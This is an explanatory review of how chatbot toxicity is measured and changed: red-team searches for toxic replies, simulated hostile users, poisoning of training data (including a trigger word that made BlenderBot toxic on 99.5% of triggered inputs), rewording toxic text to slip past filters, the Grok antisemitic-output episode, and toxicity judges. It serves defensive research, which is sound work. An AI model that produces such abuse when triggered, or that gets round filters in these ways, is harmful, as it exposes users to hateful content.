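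Fifty people compared the fluency of EvoTox's questions with that of jailbreaks and the original HarmfulQA questions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive numbers favor EvoTox. EvoTox scored 0.50 against jailbreaks and −0.14 against the originals, so its questions read almost as naturally as the originals. But fluent questions can still be uncommon. Few users ask a chatbot how to break into a computer network, and even fewer rephrase the question to get a racist answer.

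### Rescoring with a detector the search did not use

A search for toxic replies also finds replies that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose a chatbot never gives a toxic reply, but the detector flags 1 percent of its replies anyway. Random testing would put the toxicity rate at 1 percent. A search that tries 50 messages and keeps the one whose reply scores highest would end with a wrongly flagged reply in about 40 percent of runs (1 − 0.99^50). A generator trained on these results would learn to write more messages that trigger false alarms. If a second detector with the same error rate but independent errors checked the reply each search kept, both detectors would flag it in only about 0.4 percent of runs.

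This probably happened to Hong and colleagues. They print four of the Llama 2 replies that their classifier labeled toxic. In one, the chatbot thanks the user for asking and explains that a medical career is unrealistic because the user is a language model. The classifier put the probability that this is toxic at 94 percent. Another reply denies that college football exists. These answers are absurd but polite, and if they are typical, many of the 196 finds are false alarms. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, nonsense text can also get a high score from the classifier, so the training rewards natural language. This keeps the messages readable but doesn't stop the classifier from scoring polite replies as toxic.

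ToxicBuddy's results on DialoGPT show the same pattern. Si and colleagues had used Perspective to select the posts that the generator learned from. By Perspective's scores, 8.27 percent of the generator's messages drew toxic replies, but by the safety classifier's, only 3.70 percent did. When they made the generator start its messages with phrases that had worked before, Perspective's figure rose to 10.70 percent while the safety classifier's fell to 3.27 percent. Both figures rose for the two BlenderBot models, so the phrases probably did draw more toxic replies from them.

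Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) built this check into their experiment in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*. DialoGPT played both sides of 100 conversations, with an attack on the third turn. An automatic procedure wrote several candidate messages that fitted the conversation, and in the main version three toxicity detectors together selected the most toxic one. In the check, Toxic-bert selected the message alone, and the other two detectors, Perspective and a safety classifier, scored the chatbot's replies. By their scores, the attack worked about as well as in the main version. Human raters, three per conversation, judged about 20 percent of the replies in the main version toxic, close to Perspective's figure.

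This is good evidence that the replies were toxic, though the test was easier to pass than it would be for a search like Hong and colleagues'. The search used the detectors to choose among the attacker's messages, not the chatbot's replies, so it had less opportunity to exploit their mistakes about replies. Agreement between two detectors is also weaker evidence if both were trained on similar data, since they may make the same mistakes.

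EvoTox uses Perspective both to guide its search and to score the results. As an outside check, Corbo and colleagues had 30 psychologists and psychotherapists rate replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved ones averaged 4.5. So the search found more toxic replies, and Perspective's moderate scores may understate how harmful they were. The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.42, and all were Western Europeans. They did not rate any replies to jailbreaks, so only Perspective's scores support EvoTox's advantage over jailbreaks.

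### Simulated users over many turns

Some chatbots turn abusive only after several exchanges. To test for this, a tester gives a language model a role or a goal and has it converse with the chatbot, using the whole conversation so far as input for each message. A judge can then score each conversation reply by reply or as a whole.

Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 conversations for each of several kinds of simulated user, with up to eight turns per speaker. When the simulated user tried to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. They were also more likely if all the earlier replies had been offensive. The researchers conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and that developers should stop such conversations early. That is plausible, but some simulated users may simply have been more provocative than others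 throughout, which would produce the same pattern.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, trained a model to act as a hostile user, using artificial dialogues made of online comments. When the comments were in random order, 10 percent of five-turn conversations with DialoGPT contained a toxic reply. When they were arranged from mild to toxic, so that the model learned to escalate, the figure was 42 percent. On three other chatbots, it ranged from 34 percent for BlenderBot-large to 67 percent for BlenderBot-small.

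These are rates per conversation, and they look high partly because each conversation contains five replies, any of which could be toxic. If the replies were independent, 67 percent per conversation would correspond to about 20 percent per reply, and 34 percent to about 8 percent. The simulated user was also often abusive. These three chatbots gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic message in only 10 to 12 percent of conversations. With 100 conversations per setting, the margin of error on the 67 percent figure is about 9 points either way.

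Chen and colleagues also argue that single-message tests overlook most of the danger. They collected 205 opening lines that had led to a toxic reply at some point in a five-turn conversation with DialoGPT. Only 37 of them drew a toxic reply when sent alone, so a single-message test would have missed 82 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the conversations allowed five replies instead of one, and the toxic reply may have been a response to a later message. DialoGPT's replies were also partly random, so some of the lines would not have led to a toxic reply a second time, even in a full conversation. A fairer test would send each line alone five times. Their pilot experiment is more persuasive. Five harmless questions drew harmless replies when asked separately but led to an antisemitic remark when asked in the same conversation.

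Simulated users, which *CompanionSafe* also relies on, make chatbots harder to compare. Each message from the simulated user depends on the chatbot's previous reply, so no two chatbots get the same test. A rude chatbot may provoke the simulated user into rudeness, which makes the chatbot's next reply worse. This happens in real conversations too, but in a test it makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between two chatbots comes from the chatbots and how much from the messages they received.

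### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

Studies from 2026 that compare simulated users with real ones mostly find the simulated users too easy to please. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarized what each user wanted in about 1,000 logged chatbot conversations, then had seven simulators pursue the same goals with a chatbot. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. Those six also praised the chatbot more, expressed more joy and volunteered more about their supposed lives.

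The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came much closer to matching them. Liu and colleagues sorted each user message by the kind of feedback it gave, such as praise, complaint or none, and measured what share of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real mix. This was 7 percent for UserLM and 25 to 45 percent for the others. Some of the logged conversations came from the same collection that UserLM was trained on, which probably helped it. Giving the other simulators a detailed persona did not make them more lifelike overall, and they revealed even more personal information.

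An evaluation with such agreeable users would probably underestimate how often a chatbot is rude in ordinary use, because it lacks irritated and careless messages. Simulated users can also show "atypical levels of patience", according to *ConvApparel*, a Google Research dataset for measuring how realistic they are. This may worsen the underestimate, because a real person who gets the same useless answer three times may start swearing, and a tester needs to know how the chatbot responds.

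Telling a simulator to be difficult is an unreliable remedy. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the default style of language models matched that of real users only 6 to 8 percent of the time. When instructed to behave in a certain way, the models overdid it, to widely varying degrees. An instruction to be annoyed could thus produce mild complaints from one simulator and a stream of abuse from another. Zhu and colleagues propose basing the instructions on behavior in more than 14,000 real conversations.

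None of this directly shows how well models imitate abusive users. Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of one of their two sources, and chose conversations in which the user worked on a single task. Checking a simulated bully or troll would require logs with the abuse left in. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem because their users are real, but their method cannot show how those users would respond to the new model's reply.

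The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. The tested system's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated users also ran into different failures than people did, and they worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The study measured task success, and toxicity rates may be more or less sensitive to the choice of simulator. But if two laboratories use different simulators and report toxicity rates a few points apart, the simulators alone could account for the difference.

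## How training data, retraining, instructions and filters change the rate

Weeks and colleagues found that how often a chatbot gives toxic replies depends on the input as well as the training data. When 5 percent of the training conversations contained toxic messages, their two test chatbots gave toxic replies to about 1 percent of clean inputs and about 20 percent of toxic ones. Their group includes Bimal Viswanath, who leads the Virginia Tech project, which was set up partly to learn whether a chatbot trained on 5 percent toxic data would give toxic replies 5 percent of the time. The US National Science Foundation funded the project with $600,000.

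### Changing one stage at a time

Researchers can't tell from a finished chatbot's toxicity rate alone which part of the pipeline is responsible, so they build two versions that differ in a single stage, such as the retraining data, and send both the same inputs. They keep the base model, instructions, sampling settings and judge the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the stage they changed. Reporting the rates for clean and toxic inputs separately helps, because a change can greatly affect one rate and barely affect the other.

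A chatbot retrained on contaminated conversations should be compared with the same chatbot retrained on clean ones, because retraining can change its behavior even if the data contains no abuse. Similarly, deleting toxic data leaves less training data, which can itself affect the results. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39 percent of the total, from the training data of small language models significantly reduced their measured bias. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered general performance by the same amount but reduced bias less, so the loss of data alone cannot explain the improvement. The study measured bias rather than toxic replies, but a toxicity study that deletes data needs the same control.

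Training is also partly random, so two chatbots built the same way can have different rates. Weeks and colleagues therefore trained each version five times on different random samples of conversations. At 5 percent contamination, one chatbot's toxicity rate on clean inputs averaged 1.14 percent across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. A researcher who trained it once could easily have measured 0.9 or 1.4 percent.

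### Toxic conversations in the retraining data

In experiments from 2023, Weeks and colleagues retrained two test chatbots on simulated conversations, with other chatbots playing the users. One was DD-BART, the small chatbot they built themselves. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had fine-tuned on conversations chosen to show empathy, personality and knowledge.

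Each trial used 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic test messages. The clean ones came from PersonaChat, a collection of friendly conversations between paid workers. The toxic ones came from Reddit threads in which someone had answered a toxic comment with another toxic comment. Using these threads makes a toxic reply more likely, so the rates for toxic inputs reflect behavior under strong provocation.

The table gives average rates for the strongest attack overall. Contamination is the share of training conversations with at least one toxic message, which may differ somewhat from the share of training replies that are toxic.

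| Contamination | DD-BART, clean inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 9.58% | 4.64% |
| 5% | 0.58% | 1.14% | 20.74% | 17.24% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 37.80% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |

At every level of contamination, the rate of toxic replies was lower than the contamination level for clean inputs and higher for toxic ones. A tester could still measure a 5 percent rate at 5 percent contamination by coincidence, if between a fifth and a quarter of the test messages were toxic.

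The rate of toxic replies also doesn't rise in fixed proportion to contamination. For toxic inputs, the first 1 percent of contamination raised DD-BART's rate from under 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. For clean inputs, 1 percent contamination had almost no effect, but going from 10 to 30 percent multiplied DD-BART's rate by more than six. A developer who tested a lightly contaminated chatbot only on polite messages would wrongly conclude that the contamination was harmless.

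The rate depends on the kind of toxic text as well as the amount. Weeks and colleagues compared three sources of toxic messages. At 30 percent contamination, the strongest source raised DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to clean inputs to 21.98 percent, while the other two raised it to only 1.52 and 1.96 percent. Toxicity tied to a trigger can leave the clean-input rate almost unchanged. In one test, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 0.58 percent of clean inputs and 99.50 percent of inputs containing the trigger word. All these rates are probably too low, because the classifier that counted toxic replies missed about a third of the toxic comments in its own test. A later section shows how to correct for this error.

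Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's training in empathy may explain why it resisted contamination better, but their comparison changes several things at once. BlenderBot was also larger and had a different base model, and the researchers retrained it with different settings and a different simulated user. It wasn't always more resistant, either. At 1 and 5 percent contamination, it had the higher rate on clean inputs. A better test would fine-tune the same base model with and without the empathetic conversations.

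### A larger chatbot and subtler toxicity

Three years later, a team including some of the same researchers tested BlenderBot, BART (the base model of DD-BART) and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). Llama-2-Chat dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, but it is about 50 times the size of BART, and Meta had trained it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned all three models on PersonaChat conversations mixed with toxic replies from existing datasets.

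The researchers used two training mixtures, one in which 30 percent of the examples had openly offensive replies, such as insults, threats and hate speech, and another in which 10 percent had replies whose toxicity is hard to see without the preceding message. These subtler replies agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion about a person or group, or ignored signs that the user was in danger, for example of self-harm. To measure the result, the researchers trained a classifier for each mixture that reads both the message and the reply. The table shows the rates on toxic inputs, averaged over three trials.

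| Training data | BlenderBot | BART | Llama-2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (test for offensive replies) | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 30% offensive replies | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
| The same data after filtering | 6.5% | 12.6% | 28.2% |
| Clean (test for context-dependent toxicity) | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| 10% context-dependent toxic replies | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |
| The same data after filtering | 42.6% | 52.1% | 44.1% |

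Llama-2-Chat had the highest rate of offensive replies of the three chatbots, despite its size and safety training. All three had higher rates with the subtler mixture, although it contained a third as much toxic data. The two halves of the table use different classifiers and different toxic inputs, so this does not necessarily mean that chatbots learn subtle toxicity more easily.

On clean inputs, all three chatbots had rates near zero, but DD-BART had reached 22 percent at the same 30 percent contamination. This is probably because toxic replies in the newer study mostly followed provocative messages, so the chatbots learned to be toxic when provoked. In the earlier study, many toxic replies followed harmless remarks. The messages that toxic replies respond to can therefore make chatbots behave very differently, even when their datasets contain the same share of toxic replies.

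Filtering roughly halved the rates for offensive replies but did not bring any of them down to the rate for clean data. The filter in the table uses Llama-2-Chat itself to judge whether it is safe to continue a conversation, and treats "no" as a sign of toxicity. Filters based on OpenAI's and Perspective's moderation services mostly did worse.

The full defense, Optimus, keeps the flagged examples but replaces each toxic reply with a harmless one, such as an empathetic answer that another model writes. It then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data. Finally, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of toxic and harmless replies to the same message to train the chatbot to make the harmless one more likely. With empathetic replacements, Llama-2-Chat's rate fell from 50.8 to 1.2 percent for offensive replies and from 59.6 to 3.2 percent for the subtler kind, well below the rates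 after training on clean data.

Replacing toxic replies in the training data probably works better than deleting them because it gives the chatbot harmless examples of how to answer a provocation. These far outnumber the few toxic replies that the detector missed, which may be the chatbot's main examples after deletion. Replacement alone reduced the toxicity rates of BlenderBot and BART to almost zero.

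A chatbot could also reach a rate of zero by answering every message with an apology, so the researchers checked how well its replies to ordinary messages fitted the conversation. An automatic coherence score stayed about the same or improved slightly.

How well Optimus works with a poor detector depends on which toxic replies the detector misses, though Cheruvu and colleagues say it works even with very poor detectors. They lowered the detector's recall to 15 percent for one kind of toxic reply at a time. When that kind was biased opinions or ignored danger, Llama-2-Chat's overall rate of toxic replies stayed near or below the clean-data level of 13.1 percent. The rate rose to 46 percent when the detector missed agreement with toxic remarks, the most common kind.

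### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers often remove toxic text before they train the base model, assuming that a model cannot reproduce text it was not trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also makes the finished chatbot less toxic in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a constant amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan that made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They trained each version twice.

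They then applied several treatments that make a model less toxic and measured the results with Perspective. The table shows toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. These scores cannot be compared with the percentages above, which are rates. Steering means shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

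| Pretraining data | No treatment | Instruction to be respectful | Weak steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.15 | 31.00 | 24.83 | 29.67 |
| 10% from 4chan | 46.08 | 24.84 | 20.09 | 13.02 |

The model trained on 4chan data was much more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic than the clean model after any of the treatments. The same reversal occurred on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, where DPO brought the score to 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 4chan model. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples also produced a small reversal.

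Li and colleagues argue that a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to form a clear internal representation of toxicity. With very little, its representation may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity interferes with other abilities. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the model's internal activations. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on data with 25 percent 4chan text than for the model trained on clean data. This supports the explanation, but the difference is small.

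Toxicity after DPO was lowest with 10 to 15 percent 4chan text and rose again at 20 percent. Li and colleagues call 4chan almost completely toxic, but Si and colleagues found that Perspective rated only about 28 percent of messages from its politics board as toxic. If the same holds for this data, the "10 percent" mixture was closer to 3 percent toxic, and a developer who added 10 percent purely toxic text would be adding about three times as much as the experiment did.

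The study covers a single small model, so it does not establish that developers should stop filtering. It does show that the effect of one stage can depend on the stages after it. Comparing untreated base models would favor removing 4chan data, but comparing the models after DPO would favor keeping some of it. Developers should therefore test a change to any one stage in the complete system that users will get.

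### Instructions, personas and the Grok episode

Instructions are the easiest stage to test, because changing them requires no training. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues told an early ChatGPT to speak exactly like a given person and changed nothing else. They collected more than half a million outputs, using 90 personas and 123 subjects, such as genders and religions. Some personas made ChatGPT up to six times as toxic as the default, according to Perspective's scores.

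That figure is a maximum, not the result for a typical persona. Toxicity also varied with the group ChatGPT was writing about, so a persona's overall rate can greatly understate its toxicity toward some groups. The results are for a 2023 model, but the experiment is a good template for testing any chatbot that lets developers or users choose its persona.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI said that an update on July 7 had accidentally added old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

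To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a system at a time. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI identified three passages in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. An instruction to match a post's tone would probably raise the toxicity rate mainly for hostile posts, so a test with friendly messages might have missed the problem.

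The accidental update may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training probably played a part. Musk complained on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025)).

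These accounts can both be true. The ablations suggest that Grok would not have behaved as it did without those passages, but another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. A tester could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model by running both models on the same posts, with and without the passages, and comparing the four rates.

xAI soon found another route to the same kind of output. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", as Willison reports from a later xAI statement. The company again responded by changing the instructions. For a chatbot with web search, the search results are part of the context, so its toxicity rate can change even if the developer changes nothing.

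### When one classifier both filters and measures

Researchers often use a toxicity classifier to remove toxic training data and then use the same classifier to check whether the chatbot has improved. This makes the filter look better than it is. Toxic text that the classifier misses stays in the training data, and the chatbot learns to produce similar text, much of which the classifier also misses.

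Cheruvu and colleagues provide good evidence for the first half of this problem. They measured how much of each kind of subtle toxicity Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service detected. They then used each service to choose which training replies to replace with empathetic ones, and used a separate classifier to test the resulting Llama-2-Chat chatbots before any DPO.

| Kind of toxic reply | Perspective detected | Chatbot's rate afterwards | OpenAI detected | Chatbot's rate afterwards |
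|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic remark | 84.0% | 8.9% | 69.5% | 19.1% |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 50.5% | 15.0% | 83.7% | 5.9% |
| Ignores danger to the user | 19.7% | 31.8% | 36.5% | 34.3% |

With both services, the chatbot produced more of the kinds of toxicity that the service detected less often. Biased opinions were rarer than agreement with toxic remarks after OpenAI's filter but more common after Perspective's. Even if some kinds are easier to learn, that would not explain this reversal.

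The same blind spots also affect the count. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 toxic replies per 100 messages, of which 10 agree with toxic remarks and 10 ignore danger. After filtering with Perspective, 1 reply agrees with a toxic remark and 9 ignore danger, so the true rate has halved. If Perspective also counts the replies, with the detection rates in the table, the measured rate falls from about 10.4 to 2.6 percent, and the filter appears to have removed three quarters of the toxicity.

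In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured the same models with two classifiers, which shows roughly how large this effect can be. They trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, from scratch with several methods for reducing toxicity. One method took training examples that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.25 and replaced them with clean text. Their own method, IF-Guide, estimates which words in the training data make toxic output more likely and penalizes the model for predicting them. It also uses Detoxify to select the examples of toxic output that guide this estimate.

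The table shows the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic output in 25 tries, as measured by Detoxify and by ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier for implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. Brackets show the reduction relative to the untreated model.

| Method | Detoxify | ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Removing examples with banned words | 44.8% (−24%) | 45.5% (−19%) |
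| Removing examples flagged by Detoxify | 35.7% (−40%) | 41.0% (−27%) |
| DPO | 43.3% (−27%) | 40.6% (−28%) |
| Steering word choice with a reward model | 13.8% (−77%) | 27.8% (−51%) |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% (−89%) | 23.0% (−59%) |

Filtering with Detoxify clearly beat DPO when Detoxify scored the results, but the two were about equal when the other classifier did. DPO, which did not use Detoxify, achieved nearly the same reduction on both measures. However, using Detoxify both to filter and to score may not explain the whole difference. The reward model, a separate system, also did much better on Detoxify's measure, so implicit toxicity may just be harder to remove. IF-Guide was the best method on both measures, but its advantage over the untreated model shrank from a factor of nine with Detoxify to about two and a half with the other classifier.

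Weeks and colleagues' filter experiments were circular in another way, because the same classifier helped select the toxic text for the attack, filtered it out of the training data and counted the chatbots' toxic replies. This is probably why the filter caught about 97 percent of the toxic text in DD-BART's training data, compared with 66 percent of the toxic comments in the classifier's ordinary test.

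If 30 percent of the training data is toxic and the filter removes 97 percent of the toxic text and nothing else, about 1.3 percent of the remaining data is still toxic. That is enough to matter, since contamination of 1 percent raised DD-BART's rate on toxic inputs to nearly 10 percent. A filter trained only on insults caught just 70 percent of the toxic text, which would leave contamination of about 11 percent.

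They then repeated the experiment with toxic text they had reworded to escape detection. The table gives the rates on toxic inputs at 30 percent contamination.

| Filter | DD-BART, original text | DD-BART, reworded text | BlenderBot, original text | BlenderBot, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 40.06% | 33.78% |
| Own classifier, on training data | 5.86% | 36.72% | 2.22% | 15.84% |
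| Perspective, on training data | 10.86% | 31.00% | 10.80% | 13.14% |
| Own classifier, on training data and replies | 5.42% | 18.24% | 1.02% | 13.68% |

Rewording made the toxic text slightly less effective when there was no filter, but much more effective when there was one. When the researchers' own classifier filtered the training data, rewording raised DD-BART's rate from 5.86 to 36.72 percent on toxic inputs and from zero to 8 percent on clean inputs. Perspective appeared to filter the original text less well than the classifier did, but the reworded text better. At the recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective caught only 17.3 percent of the toxic text, so the researchers used 0.5.

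Weeks and colleagues could see the increase only because they trained the measuring classifier further on reworded examples before counting toxic replies in the reworded experiment. They left the filter unchanged. If they had used the old classifier for both filtering and measuring, much of the reworded abuse could have passed the filter and then gone uncounted, and the defense would have seemed to work.

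Filters on the chatbot's replies create the most extreme form of circularity. If a filter blocks every reply that a classifier flags, the same classifier will always measure a toxicity rate of zero, no matter how much abuse it misses. The filter in the last row of the table drafts 20 replies and discards the flagged ones, but it sends the least toxic draft if all 20 are flagged, which is the only reason the row doesn't show exactly zero. The 5.42 percent for DD-BART with the original text is thus the share of toxic inputs for which the classifier flagged every draft, and it excludes any abuse the classifier missed.

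## From fixed toxicity classifiers to language-model judges

Most of the studies described so far measured toxicity with fixed classifiers, mainly Perspective API. A fixed classifier has one built-in definition of toxicity, while a language-model judge applies whatever definition the tester writes into its prompt. Researchers are moving to judges partly for this flexibility and partly because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will shut it down on December 31, 2026.

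### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw meant Perspective's score, which runs from 0 to 1, as the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, not as a measure of severity. According to documentation quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Scores from Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data that Jigsaw published, mean the same thing.

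The scores can mislead even when read as probabilities. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose that 80 percent of the texts with a score of 0.8 in such a dataset are toxic. If only 5 percent of a chatbot's replies are toxic, but its toxic and non-toxic replies otherwise resemble those in the dataset, then about 17 percent of its replies with that score are toxic (0.8 × 5 / (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 95)).

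Perspective's published definition of toxicity also differs from the one raters used to label its training data. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the raters could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. A judge that applies the published definition will therefore disagree with Perspective on some texts even if neither makes a mistake.

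Perspective also scores a chatbot's reply without the message it answers, and it reads only the first 501 characters, so it misses any abuse after that point. It works better in some of its 18 languages than in others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Researchers knew about many of these problems and used Perspective anyway. Conversation AI, the research project behind it, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models made too many errors. But Perspective was free, fast, and required no preparation of the text. Once *RealToxicityPrompts* and other benchmarks had adopted it, researchers had to use it too if they wanted to compare new results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models,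 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data, and 83 as a baseline for other detectors. The remaining 18 are critiques.

### Silent retraining and the shutdown

Jigsaw had to retrain Perspective from time to time because slurs and coded language change. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), the company's researchers describe a complete replacement, a single multilingual model that reads text character by character and handles disguised spellings better than the systems they compared it with. Users could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update.

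The effect on research was large. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023, two and a half years after their release. The number that counted as toxic had fallen 46 percent, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. The researchers also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark then only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic.

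Updates like these can make a new method look better than it is. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent when the same researchers rescored its published outputs. A new method scored in 2023 could have looked better than older published results only because Perspective had changed.

After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets. A researcher can then run a new judge on the texts and compare its verdicts with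 Perspective's scores.

The archive cannot provide scores for future chatbot replies. To compare a chatbot from 2027 with one that Perspective scored in 2024, a tester would need the older chatbot's replies so that the same judge could score both sets. This comparison is impossible if the older study published only its rates.

### Fixing the version and publishing the prompt

A closed language model can create the same dependence, because the company that runs it can also retrain or withdraw it. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's moderation service, which is free and has a fixed list of thirteen categories. OpenAI may change the model behind the service's name, "omni-moderation-latest".

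Testers can avoid silent changes by using a dated version of a model, or one whose weights they can download and keep. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, considered both options when they needed toxicity scores for 4.65 million posts about immigration on X. They rejected Perspective because it scores the likelihood of toxicity, and they wanted to measure severity. On a test set that people had rated from 1 to 5, scores from the April 14, 2025 version of GPT-4.1-nano correlated at 0.77 with the human ratings. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, reached 0.72. They chose Gemma because GPT-4.1-nano cost almost ten times as much, and they paid $20.52 for the whole job.

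Choosing Gemma also makes the study easier to repeat, because researchers can keep their own copies of the model, while OpenAI can retire a dated version of its own. However, a high correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a judge's scores are at the right level. A judge that scored every post one point too high would have the same correlation as an accurate judge, but it could greatly overstate how many posts pass a given threshold.

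Publishing the prompt also lets readers see which definition of toxicity the judge applied and lets others reuse it. With Perspective, outsiders could only guess why a score was high. But a fixed version and a public prompt don't make a judge accurate. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports that language models mistake addressing someone as "you" for toxicity, and a judge with this bias will repeat it in every study that uses the same version.

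A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, even at a temperature of 0. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested language models as judges on 534 examples, mostly chatbot answers. They ran the 12 best models five times with each of three prompts at that temperature. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5 percent for every combination of model and prompt, but none of the larger models was perfectly consistent. A tester can measure this variation by running the judge twice on the same replies and comparing the two toxicity rates.

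### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge's prompt starts with a definition of toxicity. A definition that covers more borderline cases leaves less open to interpretation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility in online discussions of AI, gave its judges the definition and boundary rules it had settled on for its human labels. Of these judges, GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the human labels (kappa = 0.72).

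People who rate messages usually need context. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers rated each message with ten seconds of the surrounding chat, and they agreed with the language model about as well as with each other. A judge of chatbot replies needs at least the user's last message. The prompt also has to specify which turn to judge, or the judge may attribute the user's abuse to the chatbot.

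The prompt then asks for a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, print a complete prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 7. It defines 1 as completely neutral or harmless and 7 as explicit hate speech, dehumanization or a direct attack. Three examples follow: a harmless description of rain, a stereotype about slow Southerners, which gets a 4, and a hateful demand to deport Mexicans, which gets a 7. The examples effectively extend the definition, because the description of the scale alone doesn't show that a politely worded stereotype belongs in the middle.

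The last instruction sets the output format, so that a program can read thousands of verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ask for JSON, a standard format for labeled data, with a single field for the score. In tests by Biskupski and Kleber, nearly all models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could produce JSON, but most also added other text around it. Asking for an explanation before the verdict also worked slightly better than asking for the verdict first.

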